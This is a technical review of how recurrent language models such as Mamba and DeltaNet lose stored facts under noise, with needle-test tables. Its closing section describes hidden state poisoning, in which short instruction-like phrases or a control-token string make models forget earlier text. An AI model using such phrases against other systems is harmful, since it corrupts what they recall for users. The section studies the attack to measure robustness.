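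### Does the state fade?

Sridhar and Johansen (2026), in *Echo*, attribute recall failures to decay. If decay is the cause, recall should worsen with distance, and it did in one of their tests. A small Mamba-2 model trained on 64-token sequences found a single fact with 88.6% accuracy at 64 tokens, 66.9% at 512, 37.3% at 1,024 and 2.0% at 2,048.

But all the longer sequences exceeded the training length. Recall also fell in a model that combined Mamba-2 with attention, from 88.5% to 5.0% at 4,096 tokens, although attention keeps its entries without decay. The unfamiliar length may therefore explain much of the decline in both models.

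Sridhar and Johansen's larger experiment fits the decay account less well. A Mamba-2 model with 50 million parameters scored about 3% on MQAR at distances of both 64 and 4,096 tokens, and with both 4 and 32 pairs. They take this as evidence of a structural limit, but a training failure seems more likely. Their Mamba-2 model with only 1.1 million parameters averaged 55.1% on a version of MQAR after training on other recall tasks. The larger model was trained separately on each combination of distance and number of pairs, much like the models that failed in Boesch and Wee's experiments.

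Echo replaces attention with running sums of products of keys and values. These sums don't decay, and Echo reached 100% in every MQAR setting. This result doesn't isolate the effect of decay either, because Echo also corrects for overlap between keys when it reads the memory. It doesn't rescale each key to length one, because that would strengthen weak noise keys along with weak fact keys. DeltaNet's rescaling could therefore hurt recall when noise follows the pairs, even though it may have helped when noise separated keys from values.

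Decay may still be part of why training fails. Suppose a model keeps 90% of its state at each token when training starts. After 50 noise tokens, only 0.5% of a fact remains, and the training signal that passes back through the state shrinks by the same factor. Training on shorter distances between a fact and its query would restore the signal, and the model could then learn to decay less. This explanation is compatible with a flat accuracy curve, because accuracy would already be at chance at 64 tokens. All three recurrent designs that failed have decay. Running DeltaNet without decay on the same noise test would show whether the failure requires decay.

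### Failures beyond the training length

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Stuffed Mamba* that Mamba-2 forgets too little. They studied pretrained models whose training sequences were about 8,000 tokens long. In one layer of a 370-million-parameter model, they plotted eight heads (parallel parts of the layer), and three still kept more than 99.7% of the first token's contribution at the end of a sequence that long. They think that on longer inputs, old content builds up and interferes with everything else, so the model fails to recall even recent facts. With a prompt of only newlines, some parts of the state grew sharply once the input exceeded the training length.

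To test this, Chen and colleagues made the models forget more without retraining them. They multiplied the retained share by an extra 0.9999 at each token and cut the write strength to 75%. The extra factor removes about 55% of the oldest content over 8,000 tokens. Predictions improved on long inputs but got somewhat worse on short ones. The improvement would be surprising if excessive decay were the cause.

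They attribute the over-retention to a state that is too large for the training length. A model that can store the whole training sequence does not have to learn to forget. In their experiments, each additional million numbers in the state required about 5,000 more tokens of training length before the model learned to forget reliably.

Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025) offer a related explanation. In Boesch and Wee's summary, unfamiliar lengths lead the model into states that were rare during training. Both explanations predict that problems start beyond the training length, and both fit the long-input results of Sridhar and Johansen at least as well as decay does. But neither predicts a total failure on 64-token sequences from the training distribution. The remedies also differ, since Chen and colleagues recommend longer training sequences, while the toy models needed training at shorter distances.

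Chen and colleagues nevertheless assume, like Boesch and Wee, that a model can learn to ignore filler. They note that a Mamba-2 model trained on a recall task with repetitive filler could in theory handle unlimited context this way. They don't expect the same of models trained only to predict the next token in ordinary text, as theirs were.

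## Finding one fact in repeated filler and in essays

In the recall tasks so far, each model learned during training what the noise looked like. A language model trained only on ordinary text gets no such practice, but it must still handle whatever filler a document contains. Researchers test this by hiding one sentence (the needle) in a long text (the haystack) and asking about it at the end.

### The RULER tests

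*RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) is a set of such tests with adjustable length and difficulty. A typical needle is "One of the special magic numbers for long-context is: 12345". The key is "long-context", the value is the number, and an answer counts as correct if it contains the right value. Studies of recurrent models mostly use four versions.

| Test | Filler | Value to return | Other pairs in the text |
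|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | A few short sentences, repeated | Number | None |
| Test 2 | Essays | Number | None |
| Test 3 | Essays | 32-digit random identifier | None |
| Multi-key | Essays | Number | Yes, with other keys |

The repeated sentences begin "The grass is green. The sky is blue." The essays are by the programmer and investor Paul Graham. The model must retrieve the same kind of fact in tests 1 and 2, so at equal length the tests differ only in the filler.

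Test 3 is harder partly because the identifier holds more information, up to 128 bits compared with about 23 for a seven-digit number. The identifier also has 32 digits instead of seven, and a single wrong digit makes the answer wrong.

In the multi-key version, the other pairs are look-alike distractors, such as a magic number for "large-model". With four pairs, a model that guesses among the numbers it has seen would score about 25%, so a score near that is weak evidence of recall.

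Hsieh and colleagues regard the plain needle test as a superficial measure of long-context ability. Nearly all of the 17 models they tested were almost perfect on it but lost accuracy on harder tasks as the text grew. For small recurrent models, though, even the plain test is hard enough to reveal large differences.

### Three update rules and two kinds of filler

Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, used the single-needle tests to compare DeltaNet, Mamba-2 and their own Gated DeltaNet. Each model had 1.3 billion parameters and learned from 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, in sequences of about 4,000 tokens (4K). Gated DeltaNet's update combines the mechanisms of the other two:

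S_t = α_t S_{t-1} (I − β_t k_t k_t^T) + β_t v_t k_t^T

The factor α_t is the decay, which Mamba-2 also has but DeltaNet does not. The bracketed factor, where I is the identity matrix, removes the old value using the delta rule, and is absent from Mamba-2. The scores are percentages.

| Test | Length | DeltaNet | Mamba-2 | Gated DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (repeated filler) | 1K | 97.4 | 99.2 | 98.4 |
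| 1 | 2K | 96.8 | 98.8 | 88.4 |
| 1 | 4K | 99.0 | 65.4 | 91.4 |
| 1 | 8K | 98.8 | 30.4 | 91.8 |
| 2 (number in essays) | 4K | 18.6 | 56.2 | 92.2 |
| 3 (identifier in essays) | 1K | 85.2 | 64.4 | 86.6 |
| 3 | 2K | 47.0 | 47.6 | 84.2 |
| 3 | 4K | 22.4 | 4.6 | 27.6 |

On test 2, Mamba-2 still scored 98.8% and Gated DeltaNet 99.8% at 2K, but they dropped to 17.0% and 29.6% at 8K.

Judging by test 1 alone, DeltaNet is the most robust design at 4K and Mamba-2 the weakest. On test 2 at the same length, DeltaNet scores lowest, 38 points behind Mamba-2, so length can't explain the reversal.

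### What each term does to the needle

In repeated filler, DeltaNet soon has no errors left to correct, as with a single repeated blank. The filler passage is about 24 tokens long, counting full stops, so with random keys in 64 dimensions, about 62% of the needle (1 − 24/64) remains on average, however often the passage repeats.

Essays keep introducing new keys. If every token has a random key and a write strength β of 0.1, each token removes on average a 640th of what remains of the needle. That leaves 21% after 1,000 tokens and 0.2% after 4,000, while the essay's values accumulate in the state. A trained model chooses its own keys and write strengths, so these figures only illustrate why the same rule can preserve nearly all of the needle with one filler and lose it with another.

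In Mamba-2, by contrast, the decay factor α_t shrinks the needle even when the filler adds no new information. If α is 0.999 at every token, 13.5% of the needle remains after 2,000 tokens, 1.8% after 4,000 and 0.03% after 8,000. Yang and colleagues conclude that Mamba-2 loses the needle in repeated filler because it decays old information too fast.

The missing bracket may also matter, because repeated writes add up without it. With α at 0.999 and a passage of 24 tokens, each filler association grows to about 42 times the strength of a single write, unless the model has learned to write it weakly. Gated DeltaNet also has decay, yet it scored 91.8% at 8K. Either it learned to decay less, or removing the old copy before writing the new one kept the filler associations weak, but the scores don't show which.

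Yang and colleagues credit gating with filtering out irrelevant essay text, but decay can't remove filler selectively. It helps only with text before the needle, which the model can clear just before it writes the needle. A good policy would be to clear the state early, then keep α near one and write very little. Scores for different needle positions would show whether the models do this, but the table has only one score per length.

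DeltaNet and Mamba-2 can both avoid storing filler, DeltaNet with a small β and Mamba-2 with a small step size. But DeltaNet has no way to clear many stored items at once.

### The same comparison, run again

*Gated DeltaNet-2* (Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz, 2026) and *Integral DeltaNet* (Oh, Yun and colleagues, 2026) later trained some of these designs again with the same dataset, number of tokens and 4K sequences. All the models have about 1.3 billion parameters, although Oh and colleagues leave the embeddings out of that count. We can therefore see how far the results repeat.

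| Model | Filler and value | Length | Yang and colleagues | Hatamizadeh and colleagues | Oh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2 | Repeated, number | 4K | 65.4 | 97.0 | 69.0 |
| Mamba-2 | Repeated, number | 8K | 30.4 | 55.8 | 21.4 |
| Mamba-2 | Essays, number | 4K | 56.2 | 62.6 | 65.8 |
| Gated DeltaNet | Repeated, number | 8K | 91.8 | 97.6 | 63.6 |
| Gated DeltaNet | Essays, number | 4K | 92.2 | 87.2 | 89.8 |
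| Gated DeltaNet | Essays, identifier | 4K | 27.6 | 60.6 | 20.0 |
| DeltaNet | Repeated, number | 8K | 98.8 | not included | 100.0 |
| DeltaNet | Essays, number | 4K | 18.6 | not included | 80.6 |

Some of the 2024 findings are consistent across papers. Gated DeltaNet beat Mamba-2 in both kinds of filler in all three papers, and DeltaNet still recalled the needle in up to 8K tokens of repeated filler in both papers that tested it.

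DeltaNet's collapse in essays didn't recur in the rerun by Oh and colleagues. At 4K, DeltaNet scored 80.6% and Mamba-2 scored 65.8%. At 8K, DeltaNet scored 47.6%, ahead of Gated DeltaNet at 28.0% and Mamba-2 at 23.8%. The claim that a recurrent model needs decay to cope with essays therefore rests on one trained model, and a second model with the same update rule contradicts it. Decay may still help at familiar lengths, since Gated DeltaNet was nine points ahead of DeltaNet at 4K.

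With 500 questions per setting, as in RULER, randomly choosing the questions produces a standard error of about two points at most. A gap of 62 points must therefore come from the training run, the code or the evaluation procedure. Boesch and Wee's toy models differed by as much between random seeds, and none of these needle tables reports the spread across seeds. A ten-point difference between two designs in one table deserves little weight unless another paper also finds it.

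The 8K results are also harder to interpret because 8K exceeds the training length. The transformer that Oh and colleagues trained for comparison scored 98.4% in repeated filler at 4K and zero at 8K. Unfamiliar length, as well as extra noise, may similarly contribute to a recurrent model's drop between those lengths. Comparing fillers at the same length avoids most of this problem.

### Separate gates for erasing and writing

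In DeltaNet and Gated DeltaNet, the single number β_t determines both how much old content a token removes and how much new content it adds. A model may want to do one without the other, for instance to clear an outdated entry without storing the token that made it outdated. Gated DeltaNet-2 therefore has two gates. With S̄_t for the state after decay, its update is

S_t = S̄_t + (w_t ⊙ v_t − S̄_t (b_t ⊙ k_t)) k_t^T

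Here ⊙ again multiplies entry by entry. The erase gate b_t selects which coordinates of the key are used to look up old content, and the write gate w_t selects which coordinates of the new value enter the state. The decay also acts on each key coordinate separately, a feature Gated DeltaNet-2 inherits from Kimi Delta Attention (KDA). A noise token leaves the state nearly unchanged if both gates are near zero and the decay factors are near one.

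Hatamizadeh and colleagues compared it with KDA and with Mamba-3, the latest model in the Mamba line. Mamba-3 rotates its keys by amounts that depend on the text and writes a blend of the current and previous tokens. It comes in a single-input version (SISO) and a multi-input version (MIMO), which writes several times per token. Neither version subtracts the stored value before writing. All the models in the table have the same recurrent state size.

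| Model | Repeated, 4K | Repeated, 8K | Number in essays, 4K | Identifier in essays, 2K | Multi-key, 1K | Multi-key, 4K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2 | 97.0 | 55.8 | 62.6 | 38.6 | 29.0 | 21.4 |
| Mamba-3 SISO | 63.4 | 27.8 | 59.4 | 35.6 | 44.8 | 20.2 |
| Mamba-3 MIMO | 93.0 | 35.6 | 64.2 | 72.4 | 49.4 | 18.0 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 100.0 | 97.6 | 87.2 | 54.2 | 58.0 | 27.8 |
| KDA | 99.2 | 70.6 | 89.0 | 63.2 | 54.0 | 28.0 |
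| Gated DeltaNet-2 | 100.0 | 97.8 | 93.0 | 89.8 | 72.6 | 37.8 |

In 4K tokens of essay text, the three delta-rule models each score at least 23 points higher than every Mamba model. Mamba-3's additions helped the MIMO version recall identifiers, but neither version recalled the needle in 8K tokens of repeated filler.

Gated DeltaNet-2 leads or ties in every column here. One exception, not shown in the table, is the test with identifiers at 4K, where it scored 31.8% and the older Gated DeltaNet scored 60.6%. The 60.6% is odd because it is higher than Gated DeltaNet's own score at 2K, even though the text is twice as long. The other two papers report 27.6% and 20.0% for Gated DeltaNet.

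To test whether the subtraction matters, Hatamizadeh and colleagues trained a control with the same number of parameters and the same state size. It kept the separate decay per coordinate and both sets of gates, but it wrote additively and applied the former erase gate to the query. Accuracy fell from 93.0% to 85.4% for numbers in essays at 4K, from 89.8% to 72.1% for identifiers at 2K, and from 37.8% to 30.9% on the multi-key test at 4K. So the delta rule helps, but an additive memory with good gates can still filter out essay text far better than Mamba-2 did. In other controls, identifier accuracy was 71.4% when a single number replaced the erase gate and 84.6% when one replaced the write gate, so choosing what to erase seems to matter more than choosing what to write.

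The gain from the new gates looks less certain in the rerun by Oh and colleagues. Gated DeltaNet-2 scored higher than Gated DeltaNet with identifiers at 4K (30.0% versus 20.0%), but lower with numbers in essays (74.2% versus 89.8%).

### A design that is better in one filler and worse in the other

Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual DeltaNet*, add a second correction to KDA, which starts from values instead of keys. For each new token, the model looks up which keys already hold a similar value, then shifts that content towards the new token's key:

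S_t = S'_t + γ_t v̂_t (τ_t k_t − S'_t^T e_t)^T

S'_t is the state after KDA's update, v̂_t is the new value rescaled to length one, and e_t is a gated version of it that picks out the features to search for. The number τ_t = v_t · e_t sets the scale, and γ_t, between 0 and 1, sets the strength. The aim is to stop similar values from spreading over many keys and taking up room.

The researchers trained models of three sizes on 5, 15 and 50 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu respectively, using sequences of 2,048 tokens. These training runs were smaller than those above, so the scores are comparable only with one another. The scores below are for sequences of 4,096 tokens, twice the training length.

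| Model | 130M, repeated | 130M, essays | 340M, repeated | 340M, essays | 1B, repeated | 1B, essays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-3 SISO | 3.4 | 10.0 | 19.8 | 32.0 | 16.6 | 24.8 |
| Mamba-3 MIMO | 5.2 | 3.6 | 28.0 | 35.6 | 43.2 | 56.4 |
| KDA | 52.8 | 21.0 | 64.2 | 40.6 | 96.4 | 54.2 |
| Gated DeltaNet-2 | 14.2 | 28.4 | 65.2 | 48.8 | 99.8 | 56.6 |
| Dual DeltaNet | 82.8 | 17.2 | 100.0 | 14.4 | 100.0 | 80.8 |

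At 340 million parameters, Dual DeltaNet found every needle in repeated filler but only 14.4% of those in essays, where it came last. Even at the training length of 2,048 tokens, it found only 67.2% of the needles in essays, compared with 98.4% for Gated DeltaNet-2. Yet it had the best average of the five models at this size across all twelve needle settings, which shows that an average over different fillers can hide a failure on the more natural one.

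The update rule may explain this. A noise token whose value resembles the needle's value now removes part of the needle, even if their keys have nothing in common. Repeated filler contains only a limited set of values, so this damage soon stops. Essays keep introducing new values, and their tokens can gradually erase the needle by resembling either its key or its value. But a model can learn to avoid the damage by keeping γ_t small, and at one billion parameters Dual DeltaNet did best in essays. Qian and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and an unlucky training run at 340 million parameters would produce the same pattern.

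Mamba-3 often did worse in repeated filler than in essays of the same length. At 340 million parameters and 2,048 tokens, the SISO version scored 36.6% in repeated filler and 86.0% in essays. Decay that depended only on length would harm both equally, so the build-up of identical writes under an additive rule is a plausible cause. It can't be the only one, because Gated DeltaNet-2, which subtracts the old value, showed a smaller gap in the same direction at 130 million parameters. A few short sentences repeated many times are also unlike most web text, and a small model may keep repeating them instead of answering.

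### Keeping a running average of old states

Decay and erasure share a drawback, since the model can't recover what it has removed. Oh and colleagues keep a second matrix X_t, an average of earlier states that changes slowly:

X_t = λ_t S_t + (1 − λ_t) X_{t-1}

The readout mixes S_t and X_t in proportions that depend on the current token. Each key coordinate has its own λ_t and its own proportions. Training starts with λ at about 1/1024, so the average initially reaches back roughly a thousand tokens.

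Suppose that the fast state S holds a fact at full strength for 500 tokens and then loses it. With λ fixed at 1/1024, the average X holds the fact at 39% strength by then and at about 5% after another 2,000 tokens, so X also loses the fact, but more slowly. Brief disturbances in S change X very little, while content that stays in S for a long time builds up in X. This suits a needle surrounded by changing noise.

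Oh and colleagues show the trade-off in a small example. A memory stores three answers, No, Yes and Yes, under three keys, the first of which is the sum of the other two. Any single matrix must return, for the first key, the sum of what it returns for the others. If it returns Yes for both of those, it also returns Yes for the first, so no choice of decay or erasure can get all three right. Two matrices can return all three answers correctly if the model blends them differently for different questions. The researchers acknowledge that the failure depends on the unusual choice of keys.

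In the needle tests, adding the average to KDA improved both retention and filtering. Accuracy rose from 78.4% to 92.4% at 8K of repeated filler, and from 70.0% to 99.6% for numbers in 4K of essays. Adding it to Gated DeltaNet-2 lowered the same two scores, from 97.8% to 85.8% and from 74.2% to 65.2%, but raised multi-key accuracy at 2K from 32.8% to 67.2%. The second matrix is as large as the first, so the models with the average have twice the recurrent state of those without it. Testing a KDA model with one matrix of double the size would show how much of the gain comes from averaging.

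### Needles and real documents

A magic number in an essay is easy to notice because it doesn't belong there. Documents usually contain many facts that look equally worth storing, so needle scores might be a poor guide to ordinary use. Readers can check this against the average that the same papers report over six tests on real text, including question answering and extraction from web pages and medical reports. The papers that state a limit cut the input to about 2,000 tokens.

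| Paper | Model | Needle in repeated filler, 4K | Needle in essays, 4K | Real-text average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | DeltaNet | 99.0 | 18.6 | 26.2 |
| | Mamba-2 | 65.4 | 56.2 | 29.8 |
| | Gated DeltaNet | 91.4 | 92.2 | 30.6 |
| Oh and colleagues | Mamba-2 | 69.0 | 65.8 | 28.6 |
| | DeltaNet | 100.0 | 80.6 | 32.8 |
| | Gated DeltaNet | 91.6 | 89.8 | 34.7 |

In both papers, the essay test ranks these three models in the same order as the real-text average, even though DeltaNet and Mamba-2 swap places between the papers. Repeated filler gives a different order both times. This suggests that essays are the more informative haystack, but the agreement does not hold generally. In the second paper, KDA had the best real-text average of the single-state models, at 35.4%, but scored only 70.0% in essays. Qian and colleagues found that Dual DeltaNet had the best real-text average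 of the models with 340 million parameters but the worst essay score.

The gap between models was also smaller on real text. In tests by Hatamizadeh and colleagues, Gated DeltaNet-2 led Mamba-2 by 51 points with identifiers at 2K, but by 3 points on real text (29.9% to 26.8%). Yang and colleagues saw a similar narrowing and attributed it to repetition errors, which small models without instruction training often make regardless of their update rule.

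A model can score perfectly with a single needle and still have poor recall from a document of the same length. At 2K, both Gated DeltaNet-2 and the transformer in Hatamizadeh and colleagues' paper scored 100% on tests 1 and 2, but the transformer led by 38.1% to 29.9% on real text and by 54.8% to 20.0% on the medical reports. The multi-key test reflected this difference better than the single-needle tests, with 66.6% for the transformer and 51.4% for Gated DeltaNet-2, presumably because the model has to keep several similar facts apart.

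*ATANT v1.1* (2026), which promotes its own benchmark, objects that RULER only tests whether a model can read one long prompt and never involves an update or a second interaction. RULER isn't presented as testing more than that, but the objection matters for delta-rule models, whose update rule was meant to replace an old value when a new one arrives under the same key. The fact in a needle test never changes, so a model that could store a fact but never correct it would lose no points.

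## Random tokens and chosen phrases inserted into pretrained Mamba models

Other researchers have tested pretrained Mamba models with shorter noise than the needle tests use, either random tokens or phrases chosen to disrupt the model. Their results show in more detail which facts a model loses, and several of these researchers also examined the recurrent state.

### Random tokens after a list of facts

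Airlangga, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba*, gave Falcon Mamba 7B and Mamba 1.4B lists of 8 to 128 statements such as "Mike likes Todd". The question repeated the first two words of one statement and the model had to supply the third, so each statement is a key-value pair with a two-token key. The researchers tested each position with 50 lists. The standard error at each position is up to seven percentage points, so a pattern across many positions is more reliable than the accuracy at any single one.

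Recall was best near the start and end of the list and worst in the middle. People who memorise lists show the same pattern, and psychologists call the advantage at the start primacy and the one at the end recency. Decay explains recency, because the latest statements have faded least, but primacy is harder to explain, because the first statement has been fading longest.

Airlangga and colleagues then inserted random tokens between the list and the question. Accuracy fell at every position as more were added, and fell most for the latest statements. A single rate of decay can't produce this difference, since it would shrink all the stored facts by the same factor, but channels fade at different rates.

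Suppose a fast channel keeps 90% of its content at each token and a slow one keeps 99.9%. A fact from 10 tokens ago still has 35% of its strength in the fast channel and 99% in the slow one. A fact from 400 tokens ago survives only in the slow channel, at 67%. After 50 random tokens, the recent fact has almost vanished from the fast channel, while both facts have lost only about 5% in the slow one. The noise therefore weakens the recent fact more than the older one, which had already faded from the fast channel.

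Random tokens can also interfere with the facts in every channel, which may be why recall of early statements also fell. Inserting the same number of repeated blanks instead would help separate decay from interference.

### Channels that keep the first statement

To explain primacy, Airlangga and colleagues looked for channels whose state hardly fades. They counted a channel as long-memory if more than 70% of its state entries kept at least 70% of their content from the second token to the end of the list. To keep that much, an entry can lose on average about 1.1% per token over a list of eight statements, or about 32 tokens, but only 0.07% per token over 128 statements.

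These channels clustered in a few layers, especially layer 17 of Falcon Mamba. In the three layers with the most of them, the researchers made the channels keep none of their old content while the model read the first statement. Recall of that statement dropped sharply. Making the same change to an equal number of randomly chosen channels had little effect.

So the model needs these channels to recall the first statement. It is less clear whether they serve early facts in particular, because a change made during the first statement can't erase statements that arrive later. Setting the kept share to zero also removes only what a channel held before the current token, and the token itself still enters. The intervention may therefore have separated "Mike" from "Todd" instead of keeping both out. A more direct test would clear the same channels after the whole list and then compare the loss at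 each position.

The empty state at the start may also favour early facts. When Airlangga and colleagues filled the state of layer 31 with random numbers between 0 and 1 before the list began, recall in the middle improved and the curve became flatter. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) proves that the first token attracts the representations of the others in a simplified model of deep Mamba networks, which offers a theoretical reason for an advantage at the start. But the proof treats the network as a continuous process, and attraction to one token doesn't by itself explain better recall of a whole statement.

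### The same verb in every statement

Recall in the middle dropped further when every statement used the same verb. Airlangga and colleagues attribute this to the step size, Δ. They fed the model 64-token sequences in which a token recurred at fixed intervals, as well as fully random sequences. The average Δ was smallest when the token recurred every two positions and largest when the sequence was fully random.

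This measurement doesn't fit their claim that repetition makes the model forget faster, because a small Δ preserves the old state and could hurt recall only by writing new statements too weakly. A simpler explanation is interference. If every verb is "likes", all the keys share their last token, as in the look-alike test by You and colleagues, where Mamba lost 34 points. If the verbs differ, either word of the question can identify the answer.

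If random tokens get larger step sizes than repetitive ones, they erase the state faster and also write more of themselves into it. This agrees with the needle tests by Yang and colleagues, in which Mamba-2 recalled numbers hidden in repeated filler better than numbers hidden in essays at context lengths of 4K and 8K tokens.

### How influence falls with distance

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models*, proved a general result about recency. They define the influence of token s on the output at position t as the size of the change in the output y_t for a small change in the input x_s. For one SSM layer, they show that

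|∂y_t/∂x_s| ≤ C exp(−κ(t − s))

where C is a constant and κ grows with log(1/A_max). A_max is the largest share that any state entry keeps at any token. The result covers Mamba, the older SSMs with a fixed update, and many linear attention models with decay.

How quickly the bound shrinks depends on A_max. If A_max is 0.99, the bound halves every 69 tokens, but if it is 0.9999, halving takes about 6,900. In the most retentive Mamba-2 heads that Chen and colleagues plotted, halving would take at least 1.8 million tokens. The theorem proves that influence eventually fades, but whether it fades within a normal document has to be measured.

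Wang and colleagues measured influence in Mamba models of several sizes and found that, on a logarithmic scale, it fell in a straight line with distance, both before and after training. They also hid a false statement in long documents and asked the models to find it. Mamba-Codestral-7B found it more often near the end of the document than near the beginning, while the transformer Mistral-7B did about equally well at every position. These results are compatible with primacy in short lists, because the bound allows an early token to enter the state much more strongly than later ones.

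To test how recency affects robustness, Wang and colleagues trained models to sort CIFAR-10 images into ten classes. They fed in each image as 1,024 pixel tokens and read the answer from a final token. They then replaced 32 tokens with random noise.

| Model | No noise | Noise in the first 32 tokens | Noise in the last 32 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| H3 | 65.4% | 65.4% | 56.9% |
| RWKV | 47.4% | 46.6% | 15.0% |
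| Mamba | 67.4% | 65.8% | 12.6% |
| Transformer | 58.0% | 44.7% | 53.5% |

Noise in only the last 32 tokens, which form the bottom row of the image, brought Mamba's accuracy close to the 10% expected from guessing. H3 lost far less accuracy. Its update is fixed, so noise can't change how fast its state fades. In Mamba, unfamiliar pixels might have produced very large step sizes, but the experiment didn't measure them.

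Wang and colleagues infer that text appended to a prompt could easily override a language model's earlier instructions. The image results only weakly support this because these small models had learned a different task and the noise replaced tokens without lengthening the input.

### A state entry that never fades

Their remedy, polarization, fixes the decay of two state entries in each channel so that one always keeps everything it holds and the other always keeps nothing. The model learns the decay of the remaining entries as usual.

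A large Δ normally writes the new token strongly and clears old content, but in the entry that keeps everything it only does the writing. Airlangga and colleagues also suggest separating these two effects, though they didn't test it. The drawback is that noise in such an entry never fades either.

The entry that keeps nothing addresses a different problem, over-smoothing, in which the representations of different tokens become more alike from layer to layer. Wang and colleagues prove that the differences between states are at most 1 − A_min^(T−1) times the differences between the inputs, where A_min is the smallest kept share and T is the number of tokens. For long texts, this bound guarantees almost no smoothing. With A_min = 0.99 and 2,048 tokens, the factor is only about a billionth below one. Their measurements of a 1.4-billion-parameter Mamba model are better evidence, because the differences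 between tokens shrank faster in its deep layers than in those of a transformer of the same size.

They tested the remedy on MQAR. The scores are percentages.

| State entries with fixed decay | Layers | 64 pairs | 128 pairs | 256 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 98.4 | 81.8 | 36.0 |
| None | 4 | 99.2 | 82.1 | 33.5 |
| One keeps everything | 2 | 99.8 | 94.7 | 56.4 |
| One keeps nothing | 2 | 98.4 | 81.4 | 36.6 |
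| One keeps nothing | 4 | 99.7 | 92.2 | 52.2 |
| Both | 2 | 99.2 | 95.5 | 54.7 |
| Both | 4 | 99.9 | 98.8 | 81.6 |

In two-layer models, the whole gain comes from the entry that keeps everything, but in four-layer models the entry that keeps nothing also helps. The main comparison doesn't include a four-layer model with only the entry that keeps everything, so it is unclear how much the entry that keeps nothing adds to the best result. The scores also don't show how a large pretrained model would behave with such entries.

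### Numbers and names are the first to go

This report has so far covered where in a text the lost facts stood. In *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders*, Hossain, Logan and colleagues (2025) studied which kinds of token Mamba loses. They passed a text through a pretrained Mamba model and trained a second Mamba model, the decoder, to reconstruct the text from the first model's final state alone. They then counted how often each kind of token was missing from the reconstruction. The texts had 4 to 256 tokens, with a separate decoder for each length.

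For the 130-million-parameter model, the overlap score between original and reconstruction fell from 98.6 at four tokens to 66.6 at 256. In 256-token passages of news text, the reconstruction most often left out numbers (50.8%) and tokens in names of organisations (35.8%). With 1.4 billion parameters, these rates fell to 22.7% and 12.3%, but were still the highest of any category. When the input was 256 random numbers, the smaller model scored only 0.5.

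The smaller model's state has about 590,000 numbers, in principle far more than it needs for 256 tokens, so lack of room can't be the reason. Hossain and colleagues suggest that rarity in the training data contributes. In a sample of that data, each distinct number occurred 14 times on average, compared with about 16,000 times for each determiner, such as "the".

The method probably overstates the difference between common and rare tokens. The decoder is a language model, so it can fill in a missing "the" from grammar even if the state has lost it, but it can't guess a price. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that decoder errors may account for some omissions. They report more omissions at the start of a passage in the text, but more errors towards the end in a figure caption. Both can be true, because a decoder that skips one word puts every later word in the wrong place.

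If the pattern holds in longer texts, it matters for the noise tests, because needle tests and questions about documents often require a model to recall numbers and names. When a model stores these poorly, less noise is enough to make them unrecoverable.

### Phrases that make Mamba lose earlier text

Random tokens and ordinary filler harm recall by accident. Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026), in *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models*, looked for short phrases that reliably harm recall. The phrases resemble messages or instructions that a chat system might contain. The researchers call the use of these phrases hidden state poisoning because they think the phrases permanently overwrite much of the recurrent state.

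Their benchmark, RoBench25, consists of 120 abstracts from a 2025 machine learning conference, each with two true-or-false questions. The main test gives the model one abstract, then a phrase or no phrase, then six other abstracts, and then the questions. The six abstracts add about 1,600 tokens of filler, so even the test without a phrase has noise between the first abstract and the questions. The researchers ran the test in four settings: with a warning at the start to ignore any instruction to forget, with a reminder before the questions to focus on the first abstract, with both, and with neither.

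The score is (accuracy − 0.5)/0.5, with negative values counted as zero, so guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 1. The next table compares the scores for seven phrases. Mamba's scores are averages over the four settings, and those for Mamba-2 and Nemotron come from the setting with only the reminder.

| Model | Design | No phrase | With each phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba, 2.8B | SSM | 0.23 | 0.07 to 0.19 |
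| Mamba-2, 2.7B | SSM | 0.12 | 0.06 to 0.27 |
| Pythia, 2.8B | Transformer | near 0 | no consistent drop |
| SmolLM3, 3B | Transformer | 1.00 | 0.98 or more |
| Jamba-1.7-Mini, 52B | Hybrid with Mamba | 0.99 or more | 0.99 or more |
| Nemotron-3-Nano, 30B | Hybrid with Mamba-2 | 0.89 | 0.68 to 1.00 |

Mamba answered 61.5% of the questions correctly without a phrase. Five of the seven phrases lowered this by 5.0 to 8.1 points, drops too large to be chance, and the other two lowered it by less than two points. Le Mercier and colleagues report an average loss of 62% of the score. That matches the setting with neither warning nor reminder, but the loss over all four settings is about 46%. Both percentages are losses from a score that was not far above guessing.

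An earlier version of the paper reported a loss of 71%. Le Mercier and colleagues, who first posted the work in January 2026, later found that their program had cut the first letter from every answer after one of the phrases, so it marked "rue" and "alse" as wrong. Accuracy for that phrase appeared to be zero but was actually 59.7%. Zero accuracy on true-or-false questions is itself a warning sign, because a model with no memory of the text should still get about half of them right.

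### Are pure SSMs more vulnerable?

Pythia's score was already so low that it had little room to fall, so its stability is little evidence that transformers are immune. Le Mercier and colleagues added SmolLM3 for this reason. But SmolLM3 is a newer model with instruction training, and it answered nearly everything correctly. Its confidence in the correct answers might have dropped without producing more mistakes. A fair comparison needs a transformer and an SSM that both score in the middle of the range. The researchers know of no instruction-trained Mamba model of comparable size.

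Mamba-2's scores rose after three phrases and fell after four. With 240 questions per phrase, the standard error is about 0.06, so most of these changes could be due to chance. In a later search for phrases that lower Mamba-2's score, 37 of the 95 tried brought it to zero. This looks like a real weakness, although the score was only 0.12 to begin with.

The hybrids have attention layers that can still attend to the first abstract, and the seven phrases had no effect on Jamba. The Jamba collapse reported in the paper's abstract comes instead from one string with a special control token. That string also reduced Pythia's score to zero. Pythia has no recurrent state, so the string must work at least partly by some means other than disrupting that state.

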